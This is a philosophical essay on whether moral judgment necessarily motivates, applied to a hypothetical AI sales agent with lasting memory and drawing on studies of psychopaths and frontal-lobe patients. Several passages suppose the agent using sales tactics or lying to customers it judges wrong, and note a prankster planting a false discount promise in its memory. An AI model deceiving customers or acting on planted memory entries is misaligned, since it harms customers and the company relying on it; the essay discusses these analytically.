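Suppose we give the sales agent 200 opportunities to use a tactic that would help it close a deal. It judges 100 of these uses wrong and 100 permissible. It refrains from 90 of those it judges wrong and 85 of those it judges permissible, so *L* is only 0.05. The agent is cautious about sales tactics in general, and judging a tactic wrong has almost no effect on whether it uses it. With samples of this size, we couldn't even be confident that there was any link, because if there were none, a gap of five or more in either direction would still turn up by chance in over a quarter of tests.

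The figures below, all invented, compare this agent with three others.

| Agent | Refrains when it judges the act wrong | Refrains when it judges the act permissible | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to be cautious about all sales tactics | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 0.05 |
| Has a standing goal to do right, which a sale often outweighs | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Has an outside check that blocks whatever the agent itself judges wrong | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.90 |
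| Trained to do the reverse of what it judges right | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 | −0.50 |

The agent with the standing goal behaves worse than the cautious one, since it uses 40 of the tactics that it judges wrong. But its moral judgments affect its actions far more. The company could improve this agent by giving the goal more weight. Giving more weight to the cautious agent's moral judgments would be harder, because they have so little influence to begin with.

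The outside check in the table is unusual because it enforces the agent's own verdict. The agent with the highest score may therefore not care whether a tactic is wrong. To measure the agent's own motives, we should count the tactics it *tries* to use, before any check acts. An agent that tried to use 90 of the tactics it judged wrong and 90 of those it judged permissible would then score 0, however well the check worked.

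A high score also doesn't prove that the judgments are responsible for the behavior. The man with the library books might do nearly everything he thinks obligatory, and skip most of what he thinks optional, just because his interests so often agree with his moral views. Smith's argument depends on what the man does when he changes his mind about one act and everything else stays the same. John would pass that test if he stopped helping the detainees after deciding that detention was right, even though he sympathized with them as much as before.

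A low score is also not always a fault. We would want a sales agent to refuse to steal a customer's savings even if somebody had persuaded it that theft was permissible. It should therefore refrain from theft 100 times out of 100 whatever it judges, and *L* should be 0. The link is more valuable for wrongs that nobody foresaw. Suppose no rule or training covered subscription renewals, and the agent worked out for itself that it was wrong to keep renewing a subscription for a customer who had plainly forgotten about it. If its score were near zero, it would renew the subscription anyway.

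## The case that language agents have no moral beliefs at all

Some philosophers think that no current language agent makes moral judgments, which would mean that none has a reliability score *L*. On this view, the sales agent may write sentences about right and wrong, and may even treat its customers well, but it has no moral beliefs that could motivate it or fail to motivate it.

Fluent moral talk is weak evidence that language agents have moral beliefs. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare people's reactions to chatbots with seeing faces in clouds, and call the tendency "linguistic pareidolia". We usually hear language from people who mean it, so coherent or emotional text gives the impression that somebody is behind it. Freire and colleagues accept that "as-if" descriptions of an AI system's beliefs may be useful, but they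 distinguish these from the claim that the system really has some capacity, and they treat each capacity as a separate question.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) makes the most detailed case against current systems, though she thinks artificial moral agents are possible. She imagines a robot that has a belief about what is right and a desire to do it, and argues that nobody has built anything like it. She distinguishes two levels of moral agency. A "deontic" moral agent can act wrongly, which requires moral concepts and the capacity to act intentionally. A "responsible" moral agent can also deserve blame, so it must also respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

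Moral belief seems to require less than responsibility does. A six-year-old boy may believe that it is wrong to hit his sister long before anyone would blame him as they would blame an adult. So Semler's arguments about mental states and moral concepts bear directly on whether the sales agent has a moral belief, but her arguments about moral understanding could all be correct even if it has one.

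### Mental states and concepts

Semler tests current systems against two of the theories of belief that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used, and reaches the opposite conclusion. On the interpretationist theory, she asks whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system helps explain what it does. Being able to attribute them isn't enough, since we can also say that a volcano erupts because it wants to spew lava. When a chatbot invents facts, she thinks its training data or the user's prompt explains the mistake better than a false belief would. She also cites experiments by McCoy and colleagues, in which models decoded a cipher better when the hidden message was a common phrase, and sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. We would expect this from a system built to predict text. But most people also find it easier to recite the alphabet forwards than backwards,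 and this gives us no reason to doubt that they have beliefs about letters.

A more serious objection is that these systems stop learning. Semler imagines that chess gets a new rule in 2025. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess before then, would keep breaking the rule however often it lost, whereas a human player who hadn't heard of the rule would soon pick it up. Similarly, a chatbot loses whatever it learned in one conversation when the next one begins.

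This objection applies much more strongly to a bare language model than to an agent with lasting memory. If the sales agent stored a note that a new version of the product works with the customer's system, it could tell the next customer so without any change to the model. Semler herself mentions a design by Sumers and colleagues, which surrounds a language model with several kinds of memory, as a possible way forward. Agents that store, revise and discard their own memories now exist. They weaken the objection but don't remove it, because the model still determines what the agent does with each note.

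On the representationalist theory, the difficulty is explaining how a model's internal states could be about the world and not just about text. Semler borrows an example from Stoljar and Zhang in which a chatbot says that the best bananas grow in the tropics. Its only evidence would be how people use the word "banana", and no fact about a word entails anything about bananas. A child in Norway also learns where bananas grow from what people say, and her evidence doesn't entail it either, but she has eaten a banana. Lacking senses seems to matter less for understanding "wrong", because nobody can see or taste wrongness. But the agent would still have to understand what deception does to people, and it would know this only from what they write.

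Semler also doubts that current systems have the right concepts, since a system can sort things correctly by relying on the wrong features. An image classifier may tell dogs from cats by correlations that have little to do with ears or whiskers. But she allows that people themselves may not share a single concept of wrongness, and that a model built into a particular application might have concepts that the model alone lacks. She seems more willing to grant moral concepts to a future language agent than the other things a moral belief needs.

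### Acting for moral reasons

Semler then sets mental states aside, because some philosophers think a system can act for reasons without them. Patrick Butlin defines an agent as a system that learns to produce outputs because of what they contribute to its performance over a period of interaction with its environment. Some systems trained by reinforcement learning also predict the consequences of each possible action and choose the one with the highest predicted long-run reward. Butlin thinks the facts about these consequences serve as the system's reasons.

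Semler says that when ChatGPT declines to write something sexist, it acts in accordance with a moral reason but not, in this sense, *for* one. To make ChatGPT less offensive, OpenAI had people rank different answers to the same prompts, trained a second model on their rankings, and adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scored highly. (Semler groups this method with the systems that look ahead. That is doubtful, since the second model predicts ratings and not what will happen next, but her objection doesn't depend on it.) If people had ranked sexist answers highly, ChatGPT would produce them. Semler compares it to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

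The way a language agent was trained doesn't by itself show why it acts as it does now. People's moral outlook also depends on who praised and scolded them, but a woman whose parents taught her to be kind doesn't usually help others in order to earn praise. ChatGPT might refuse a request because the request demeans women, or because it resembles requests that led to low ratings. To find out which, we would have to vary the requests or look inside the model.

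Semler answers that children eventually learn to reflect critically on the principles they grew up with, which she thinks systems trained on patterns and rankings can't do. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, compare current AI systems to people who grow up under oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. They conclude that these systems lack autonomy, though they don't rule out a limited kind of artificial moral agent in the future. But someone with little autonomy may still have moral beliefs. For example, a woman who grew up in a strict sect and never questioned its teachings may well believe that dancing is wrong.

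To respond to moral reasons, an agent must first notice what is morally relevant. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids people only in the way it avoids furniture. MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas, weighed autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, but only when someone entered the relevant information in a set form. A chatbot might correctly label promise-breaking as a moral matter and a left-handed handshake as a matter of convention, but not notice a broken promise in the middle of a conversation. Semler grants that chatbots pick up on some things without being asked, such as offensive language.

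Lasting memory doesn't much help an agent notice when a moral belief is relevant. When the customer asks about her accounting system, a search of the agent's memory will probably turn up notes on accounting software before it turns up a sentence about deception. The agent may have to notice that a false answer would deceive her before it has a reason to look up what it thinks of deception.

An agent must also treat what it notices as a moral reason. Researchers at Microsoft gave several models the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas and asks which considerations matter most. GPT-4 reached the highest of the test's three stages of moral development, which the researchers compared to the level of graduate students. Semler objects that the dilemmas resembled familiar ones that may have been in the training text. She adds that picking out a moral consideration doesn't show that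 it influenced the decision. The second objection also applies to any newer model that takes the test. She also doubts that developers could easily reward moral conduct directly, because moral rules conflict, adding up every good and harm would take enormous computation, and a system that learns from people tends to copy their biases.

Finally, the agent must change its behaviour in response to its reasons. Semler suggests that a system might fail to overcome its training goals, much as someone with a severe addiction fails to overcome an urge. But internalists and externalists disagree about whether an agent can recognise a moral reason without being moved by it. Unless internalism is true, a failure at this stage can't show that the agent has no moral belief.

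### Moral understanding

Semler takes her main account of moral understanding from Alison Hills. On this account, someone who understands why a lie is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Semler thinks models only appear to do this. Almeida and colleagues found that models' answers to moral and legal problems often correlated highly with people's but differed from them systematically. B. Wang, Yue and Sun found that models often gave up correct answers when a user objected, even if the objection was invalid. Much of the other evidence is about reasoning in general. In experiments by Dziri and colleagues, for example, models went from near-perfect multiplication to complete failure as the numbers grew longer. Semler also considers Paulina Sliwa's view that moral understanding is just knowing right from wrong,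 but models did badly on a benchmark of moral knowledge too.

This is the most dated part of her case. The newest model in it is OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and models have since become far better at long chains of reasoning. Old failures at multiplication therefore tell us little about agents built since 2025, though success at it wouldn't show that they understand morality either. The finding about invalid objections matters more for the sales agent. If a customer could talk the agent out of the claim that deceiving the user is wrong by remarking that everyone in sales exaggerates, the agent would hardly count as believing it. Memory could make the agent steadier by letting it reread the claim and the grounds for it. But the agent could also store the customer's bad argument and rely on it with every later customer.

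Semler answers the complaint that she holds AI to a higher standard than people by saying that people, despite their lapses, clearly have the capacity for moral understanding. That may be so, but people also have moral beliefs that they don't understand. A man who thinks lying is wrong because his grandmother said so, and can't explain it any further, fails Hills's test but still believes that lying is wrong.

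### Feeling the pull of reasons

Some philosophers think that current systems lack the capacity to care, which they consider more basic than good reasoning. According to Semler, Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and holds that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of reasons. When people think about doing something, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this makes them care. They need some sense of what pain is, though they needn't have felt every kind. The sales agent might predict that the wrong software would ruin the customer's business, but on this view it couldn't care about that.

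If Rodogno's argument about the concept of wrongness succeeds, the agent can't properly think that deception is wrong. He compares "wrong" to "red". A blind woman with a device that detects light frequencies could sort everything she touched by colour, but she would miss connections between colours and moods that depend on how colours look. Someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what "wrong" means.

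Semler answers that the blind woman does have the concept of red, since nobody grasps a concept completely, and that the woman could learn that blue calms people and even why. Against Véliz, she points out that people sometimes have to decide against what they feel, because fear or self-interest is misleading them. Desires can also motivate without any feeling. In her example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and wanting it doesn't feel like anything. Semler adds that if people acted morally only to have pleasant feelings themselves, a crude form of egoism would be true, and most philosophers reject it.

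Semler's point about egoism doesn't establish as much as she needs. A woman moved by sympathy can help a stranger without aiming at her own pleasure, so feelings may be necessary for moral motivation even if they are never its goal. Thea's case isn't decisive either, because Thea is conscious, and her wish for a marker may count as a desire partly because it belongs to a life in which things matter to her. Semler admits that her claim about moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative, since no existing being understands morality without being conscious. She also accepts that something else would have to supply the motivation that feelings supply in people. So her reply allows that a nonconscious agent could have moral motives, but gives no reason to think that the sales agent has them.

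Emotions might also be part of moral judgments themselves. *In Defense of Emotion-Based Approach to Moral Motivation* (Wang 2023) defends this view, which comes from Linda Zagzebski and Jesse Prinz. Zagzebski's central cases are immediate verdicts such as "that was rude", which people can make only if they feel offended. But a philosophy student can say, without feeling anything, that we shouldn't interfere with people who harm nobody. "Deceiving the user is wrong" resembles the student's remark, so an agent without emotions could perhaps judge it true, but on this account the judgment wouldn't motivate the agent. Zagzebski also thinks that we understand abstract judgments through the emotional ones, which an agent without emotions has never made.

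Wang argues that emotions motivate because they are tendencies to act towards a goal, not because they are pleasant or unpleasant. Compassion, for instance, involves a tendency to relieve suffering. If Wang is right, a language agent could in principle have the motivating part of compassion without the feeling.

Lasting memory and recent progress make little difference to the arguments from feeling. A memory entry that reads "I felt guilty about misleading her" isn't guilt, and skill at programming or planning isn't evidence of feeling.

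### Commitments of its own

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models make no commitments. His conclusion is about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires actions that express an agent's commitments. We can blame a man for deliberately deceiving someone, but not for harm he causes during an epileptic seizure. Keshet says that to be committed to something, an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself and be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer meets neither condition. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake.

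Keshet thinks that language models are like the thermometer in this respect. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program selects one, usually with some randomness. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, but he attributes this to chance, not choice. A reasoning model that writes out several solutions and keeps the most frequent one doesn't thereby endorse it. If he is right, the sentence "deceiving the user is wrong" in the agent's file is about deception only for the people who read it.

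Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. On this view, someone committed to honesty stays honest when lying would benefit her, notices when she lapses, and tries to put things right. If an agent's internal states led it to do the same, a functionalist would say that it was committed to honesty, even though it wrote its replies one token at a time. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about the states in between, so he needs to explain what else it takes for states to mean something to an agent. If he means conscious experience, his argument depends on the argument from feeling. If he means that the agent uses its own states to guide and correct its conduct, we would have to find out by experiment whether a given agent does.

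His description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict the next token of existing text, and that sampling plays no part until training is over. This is true of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used for o1 and which researchers have used to teach agents to manage their memories, the model produces its own outputs and training rewards the successful ones. The results of the agent's earlier attempts therefore partly shape its behavior. This makes the agent less like a thermometer, though it doesn't prove that the agent's states mean anything to it.

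Lasting memory matters more for commitment than for feeling. One of Keshet's examples of commitment is a person who intends to keep a promise and can later recognise whether she kept it. A bare model has no record in one conversation of what it promised in another. The sales agent could store "I promised to send her the compatibility list by Friday", retrieve the entry on Saturday, see that it had sent nothing, and apologise. That is much of what a person who takes promises seriously would do. But if a prankster added an entry promising a 90% discount, the agent might try to honour that too, whereas a person who found such a note in her diary would probably wonder who had written it.

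### Speaking from many standpoints

A model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, and Keshet thinks it cannot reconcile the two. Semler draws an explanation from Shanahan and colleagues, who describe a chatbot as simulating a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, without settling on one. They give the example of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot doesn't pick an object in advance, and if you ask it to give its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, the sales agent might chat politely about its products without being either an honest salesman or a crooked one, since both would have said the same things up to that point.

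Lawyers and novelists argue both sides for a living, so being able to do so isn't by itself a sign that someone has no view. Semler's example is the actress Lupita Nyong'o, who plays very different characters but whose interviews show that she has stable beliefs of her own. Semler thinks we have no comparable evidence about a chatbot, and users can easily override its safety rules with the right instructions. She also rejects Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session might create a separate agent, partly because positing a new set of beliefs every time explains little.

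A stored claim could help fix a standpoint. If every prompt contains "deceiving the user is wrong", the crooked salesman fits the text less well. Because the sentence recurs in every conversation, we also needn't posit a new set of beliefs for each one. But many people, real and fictional, say that lying is wrong and then lie, so a hypocrite would still fit the text. A record of the agent's own conduct might do more. If its memory also listed sales it had lost by telling the truth, the hypocrite would no longer fit, whereas a list of successful lies would make him the best fit.

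The agent would also have to keep its standpoint. Suppose a customer asks it, as a joke, to play a salesman with no scruples. An agent with a settled view could play the part, go back to being honest, and delete any entry the game had left in its memory, such as "lying is fine if it closes the sale." Its memory lets it carry a view from one conversation to the next, which a bare model can't do. But if it replaced its claim about deception as readily as it updates a phone number, its memory would only show which character it had played last.

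## People who judge without being moved

Most of the people in the examples used to debate moral motivation, including Patrick and Jones, are invented, so each side can fill in their stories to suit itself, which is harder to do with real cases. Among real people, philosophers have paid most attention to psychopaths and to patients with damage to one part of the brain, because both groups seem to know right from wrong but often act as if it didn't matter. If even one of them sincerely judges that he ought to do something and has no inclination at all to do it, unconditional internalism is false.

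### Patients with frontal damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the front of the brain, near the midline. The most famous patient with damage there is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators later studied other patients with damage to this area. These patients can keep their intelligence but lose some of their capacity for emotion and considerate behaviour, a condition sometimes called "acquired sociopathy".

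Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, called these patients "walking counterexamples" to internalism. On her account, they have normal moral beliefs and make moral judgments but aren't inclined to act on them. She argued that internalists must either weaken their thesis until it is no longer interesting or keep a substantive version that the patients refute.

*Moral psychology, empirical work in* (May 2012) summarises the evidence. The patients typically score highly on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests, which grade the reasons people give when they discuss moral dilemmas, so they seem competent with moral terms. But their skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat, changes little when they encounter moral stimuli. Their own reports also suggest that they lack the usual motivation.

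In a later paper, *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies explained how these patients can hold moral beliefs without being moved by them. In her model, people need the ventromedial frontal cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. The region is also part of the pathway through which thinking about a moral proposition normally activates emotion and motivation. People injured early in life never learn the concepts properly, while those injured later keep the concepts but lose the pathway. She compares these patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who struggle to form new memories but still remember their lives before the injury, and whose beliefs about where they grew up are accepted as real beliefs.

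If she is right, moral belief and moral motivation in people depend on different parts of the brain, and an injury can cut the connection between them. A language agent would be in a similar position if its memory contained a moral claim that had no effect on its model's output, except that the agent might never have had the connection.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in defense of internalism in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. Roskies attributes three possible answers to them: the people in question lack moral concepts, they make moral judgments only in Hare's inverted commas sense, or they are motivated after all. The first two are hard to believe of someone who was injured as an adult. He presumably used moral words in the ordinary way before the injury, so an internalist would have to explain how a lesion turned his sincere opinions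 into reports of other people's opinions.

The third answer is more promising, because there is little evidence of a complete lack of motivation. Skin conductance measures arousal, and people can be inclined to return a lost wallet without any rise in arousal. Bad conduct doesn't prove a lack of motivation either, since other motives may always outweigh a weak one. Faraci and McPherson add that a condition such as depression might mask a motive, as careful packing masks the fragility of a vase. But they point out that masking doesn't help unconditional internalism. If the judgment only disposes a person to be motivated, and something blocks that disposition, the person isn't motivated.

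The tests may also miss the judgments that matter most for internalism, which is most plausible for judgments of the form "I ought to do this". A patient who agrees that it is wrong to sell human beings is judging something he will never have the chance to do. He might do well in the laboratory but fail to form a judgment about what he ought to do when he is about to spend his family's savings, and so lack the judgment as well as the motive.

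Another critic, Michael Cholbi, accepted that the patients understand moral concepts, reason normally about morality and aren't moved, but denied that they have the moral beliefs. Perhaps they only reason hypothetically, working out that *if* enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them. Roskies answers that nobody could get from this conditional to the patients' answer that selling people *is* wrong. Cholbi could say that they merely suppose that slavery is wrong, but he would then have to explain why this is a supposition and not a belief. If his only reason is that it doesn't motivate them, he has assumed internalism. The same argument could apply to the sales agent. If it says unconditionally that misleading the customer would be wrong, and draws further conclusions from this, its failure to be moved can't be the only ground for calling the claim a supposition.

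The patients' judgments aren't entirely normal, however. In studies published after Roskies's first paper, they gave ordinary verdicts on most dilemmas but were more willing than other people to approve of directly harming someone to save a larger number, for instance by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. This gives some support to the view that emotion is part of moral judgment, though the unusual verdicts are a small part of what the patients believe about right and wrong.

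### Psychopaths

Clinicians diagnose psychopathy from interviews and official records, using a checklist that covers shallow emotion, lack of remorse, and impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Unlike the brain-damaged patients, psychopaths may never have responded to morality in the ordinary way, so it is easier to doubt that they understand it.

Studies by the psychologist James Blair in the 1990s encouraged this doubt. They tested whether people could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, which even young children can do. For example, wearing pyjamas to a restaurant would be fine if the restaurant allowed it, but hitting the waiter would still be wrong. Adult psychopaths tended to treat both as equally forbidden, though as convicts they had an obvious reason to exaggerate how wrong they found everything. Young people with psychopathic tendencies seemed to err in the opposite direction,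 treating most things as permissible.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, and a comparison group outside prison, to sort the acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so condemning everything was no longer an option. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did.

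*Psychopaths and blame* raises doubts about this result. The researchers told participants that exactly half the acts belonged in each category, which made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in responses, and a clever person can learn how others use the word "moral" without sharing their concerns. Higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist also predicted worse performance, though total scores didn't.

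Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders there and 35 men without convictions. Each man answered "yes" or "no" to a question of the form "Would you do it?" In seven of the dilemmas the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to divert a trolley from five people towards one. The other 14 involved harming somebody directly. All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal harms, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly on a questionnaire with items such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend.

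In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, and that people don't need normal emotions to judge dilemmas like these.

The study is too small to show that psychopaths judge as other people do. In eight of the 11 dilemmas in which the direct harm would benefit others, the psychopaths were on average more willing to do the harm. In four, the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. With 14 psychopaths, 20 points is about three men, and the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

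Also, the men were asked what they would do, not what they thought was right. Later research separates the two. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports the result in its title, and *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites two studies that linked psychopathy to choosing to sacrifice someone but not to judging that one should. We would expect this if psychopaths' judgments were intact but had less influence on what they did.

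The "don't care" in the title is also an inference, because Cima and colleagues didn't measure whether participants cared about their answers. The psychopaths had committed serious crimes, but so had the other offenders, 35% of whom were in the hospital for murder, compared with 29% of the psychopaths. Both groups had acted against the moral views they expressed, but only the psychopaths had the unusual emotional profile.

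Other researchers have found differences in judgments where emotion matters more. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply by knowing what words mean. When the researchers separated causing physical harm from causing emotional distress, psychopathic traits affected moral judgments. By 2012 findings were mixed overall, though Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that recent studies of explicit moral judgment had found no consistent deficit.

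*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a survey that comes close to a direct test of the inverted commas reading. The participants were American online workers with different levels of psychopathy. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. Psychopathy should have been related to both kinds of answer in the same way if it only affected people's knowledge of social standards, and only to the first kind if it only affected their personal standards. The results suggested that it affected both. So some psychopathic people apparently know what society condemns and don't fully share the view, as Hare would have predicted, but it doesn't follow that they have no moral views of their own.

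### From cases to a claim of necessity

Finding moral judgment and motivation together in a thousand people wouldn't establish that judgment *cannot* occur without motivation. Nor can group averages show that any one person judges without being motivated. The psychopaths in the Dutch study may have cared less than other people about doing wrong, and each of them may still have cared a little. An externalist needs an example of someone who makes a real moral judgment and has no motivation at all to act on it.

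Patients with frontal lobe damage come closest to being real exceptions, because they had moral lives before they were injured. Even if they are exceptions, they only threaten unconditional internalism. Conditional internalism already allows for people who are irrational or psychologically abnormal, and these patients' injuries clearly put them in that group.

Faraci and McPherson observe that psychopaths seem indifferent to the moral "ought" but not to the "ought" that settles what to do. A psychopath who really makes moral judgments would therefore be a counterexample only to internalism about moral judgments. Such a psychopath might also show that people can judge an act immoral without thinking they have to avoid it.

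Evidence can also indirectly support a necessary link between moral judgment and motivation. Jesse Prinz argues that moral judgments *consist* of emotional attitudes. He cites evidence that emotion accompanies moral thought, that provoking emotions changes moral verdicts, and that people with unusual emotions make unusual moral judgments. If he is right, moral judgments cannot exist without emotion, just as water cannot exist without hydrogen. Studies of patients and psychopaths are therefore relevant to his view even when they provide no evidence about motivation. His theory predicts that people with blunted emotions will make different moral judgments, and studies so far have found that they sometimes do but often don't.

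### Whether ordinary people credit the unmoved with moral belief

If internalists are right that motivation is part of our *concept* of moral judgment, people who use the concept every day should be reluctant to apply it to someone who isn't motivated. In the early 2000s, Shaun Nichols told students about a psychopath who hurts people, says he knows it is wrong, and doesn't care. A large majority answered that he really did understand that hurting others was wrong. Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund (2013) described several scenarios in which a woman called Anna had no motivation to give to charity, and asked whether it could be that she "thinks she is morally required" to give. In most scenarios, most people said yes.

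In work published in 2015, Gunnar Björnsson, Strandberg, Björklund and others tried to repeat Nichols's study and got quite different results. People were more willing to say that an unmoved person *understood* that something was wrong than that he *believed* it. When the researchers removed what they saw as flaws in Nichols's design, their results suggested that most participants had an internalist idea of moral belief.

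*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* proposes that both sides are right because people use the word "belief" for two things. A thin belief that something is so requires only that a person represents it as true and stores it as information. A thick belief requires something more, such as being glad that it is true, endorsing it emotionally, openly avowing it, or pursuing a course of action that makes sense if it is true.

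The distinction between thin and thick belief came from studies of knowledge. In one story, Karen's parents taught her that the sun goes round the earth, and she still accepts this. In her physics exam she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true and gets full marks. Nearly half of the participants said that she knows the earth goes round the sun but doesn't believe it, which should be impossible if knowing something requires believing it. When researchers asked instead whether Karen *thinks* it, at least on some level, many more people said that she thinks it than said that she knows it. On this account, Karen believes it in the thin sense but not in the thick sense.

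The researchers then asked the same two questions about people who had lost their moral motivation. Their first story adapts an example by the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which a politician who once worked hard for the poor no longer wants to help them. He still remembers all the reasons he should. Some participants said whether he *believes* that he ought to help, and others said whether, at least on some level, he *thinks* that he ought to. The table gives the share who said yes.

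| Person in the story | Participants | "Believes" | "Thinks, at least on some level" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician who has stopped caring about the poor | 157 | 60% | 78% |
| The same, though he could help at almost no cost | 101 | 46% | 69% |
| Politician who never cared about the poor | 67 | 0% | 6% |
| Copy editor who no longer bothers to correct comma splices | 62 | 65% | 87% |
| Employee who has started lying about his overtime | 58 | 17% | 76% |
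| The same, and he knows of no moral reason against honesty | 77 | 16% | 55% |

The copy editor case shows that the gap isn't peculiar to morality. The gap was by far the largest for lying, and the paper tentatively attributes this to a difference between the duties. Helping the poor is an imperfect duty, which a person can discharge by having done enough already, so participants may have thought that the politician had done his share. Honesty is a perfect duty, so ten truthful timesheets don't excuse a false eleventh. The sales agent's claim about deception also concerns a perfect duty, which suggests that people would be reluctant to say that an agent that kept lying *believed* lying was wrong.

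The experiments are less clear than they look because the two questions differ both in the verb and in the phrase "at least on some level", which invites a yes. The politician who had never cared was a check on this, and almost nobody said he thought he should act. But his story gives no sign that he ever thought so, while in all the other stories the person remembers reasons why he should act. When the researchers made it explicit that the liar had found no moral reason against honesty, 55% said he thought he should be honest, which is not significantly more than half.

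The paper concludes that the dispute between internalists and externalists is merely verbal, because internalists are talking about thick belief and externalists about thin belief. This may explain why their intuitions clash, but the two sides can still disagree about which kind of belief moral judgment requires. An internalist can say that moral judgment is thick belief, and that someone who thinks "on some level" that lying is wrong has only picked up the idea. An externalist can reply that thin belief is enough for true moral judgment, and that whatever makes it thick is the additional element she has always said motivation needs.

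### Is a stored claim a thin belief?

A language agent easily meets part of the definition of thin belief, because a sentence in its memory is literally stored information, and thin belief requires no feeling or action. But the agent must also take the sentence to be true, not just save it as somebody's opinion. To have even a thin belief that deceiving the user is wrong, it must use that sentence as a premise. It should label a misleading discount as wrong when someone asks, infer that a half-truth designed to mislead is also wrong, and notice when another note contradicts the belief.

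An agent could do all of this and lie to every customer. It would then have a thin moral belief but no thick one, unless openly stating a belief is enough to make it thick. The account fits language agents badly here. People who declare that lying is wrong usually face some consequence if they are caught lying, so their declarations are evidence about them. An agent's declaration is weaker evidence, because it can produce the same words on request, a thousand times an hour. In the experiments, people's use of "believes" seemed to follow conduct, and it would be sensible to use the word the same way for agents.

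The distinction between thin and thick belief exposes a weakness in the argument from storage to motivation. The second premise, that the agent believes what it stores, is plausible for thin belief, but the third, that moral belief necessarily motivates, is plausible only for thick belief. No single meaning of "believes" makes both plausible. Defending the argument requires showing that the sales agent's belief is thick by looking at how it treats customers, which is what the argument was supposed to predict.

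We should be careful about relying on people's impressions here, because people tend to think a machine is more moral when they believe it is more intelligent. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, asked British participants about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. Participants rated the agent as more moral if they had read that it was highly intelligent. In a second study, Tom or OmegaAI began with low intelligence, and then a breakthrough made it superhuman. On a seven-point scale, Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 and OmegaAI's by about 1.1. In further studies, the intelligence was described only as skill at achieving goals, but people still inferred that the agent would be both better at moral thinking and more motivated to act morally. The inference about motivation mattered more for how much they trusted the agent.

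Myers and Everett accept that today's more capable systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, so an intelligent system without that training might not agree as well. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the sales agent with moral motives just because it writes well and knows the product.

### How well people's conduct follows their judgments

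It would be unfair to demand that language agents have a link between judgment and action that people don't have. Daniel Batson and his colleagues began publishing experiments on this in 1997. Each participant assigned one task to himself and another to a stranger, who wouldn't know how he had decided. One task came with a chance to win raffle tickets, while the other was dull and had no reward. Most participants took the better task, though very few said afterwards that this had been the most moral thing to do.

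In some versions, the experimenters supplied a coin and mentioned that many people thought flipping it was fairest. About half the participants flipped it. Between 85% and 90% of those who flipped ended up with the better task, though a fair coin would have given it to only about half of them, so most of those who lost must have found some way to disregard the result. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the desire to appear moral, even to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. In a later experiment, some participants made the decision in front of a mirror, and those who flipped the coin no longer favored themselves.

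The experiments are compatible with internalism, since the people who flipped the coin plainly felt some pull towards fairness. But the pull was weak, and whether they acted on it depended on something as trivial as a mirror. We can't calculate the reliability of the link, *L*, from these experiments, because we would also need to know how often people take the better task when they think there is nothing wrong with it.

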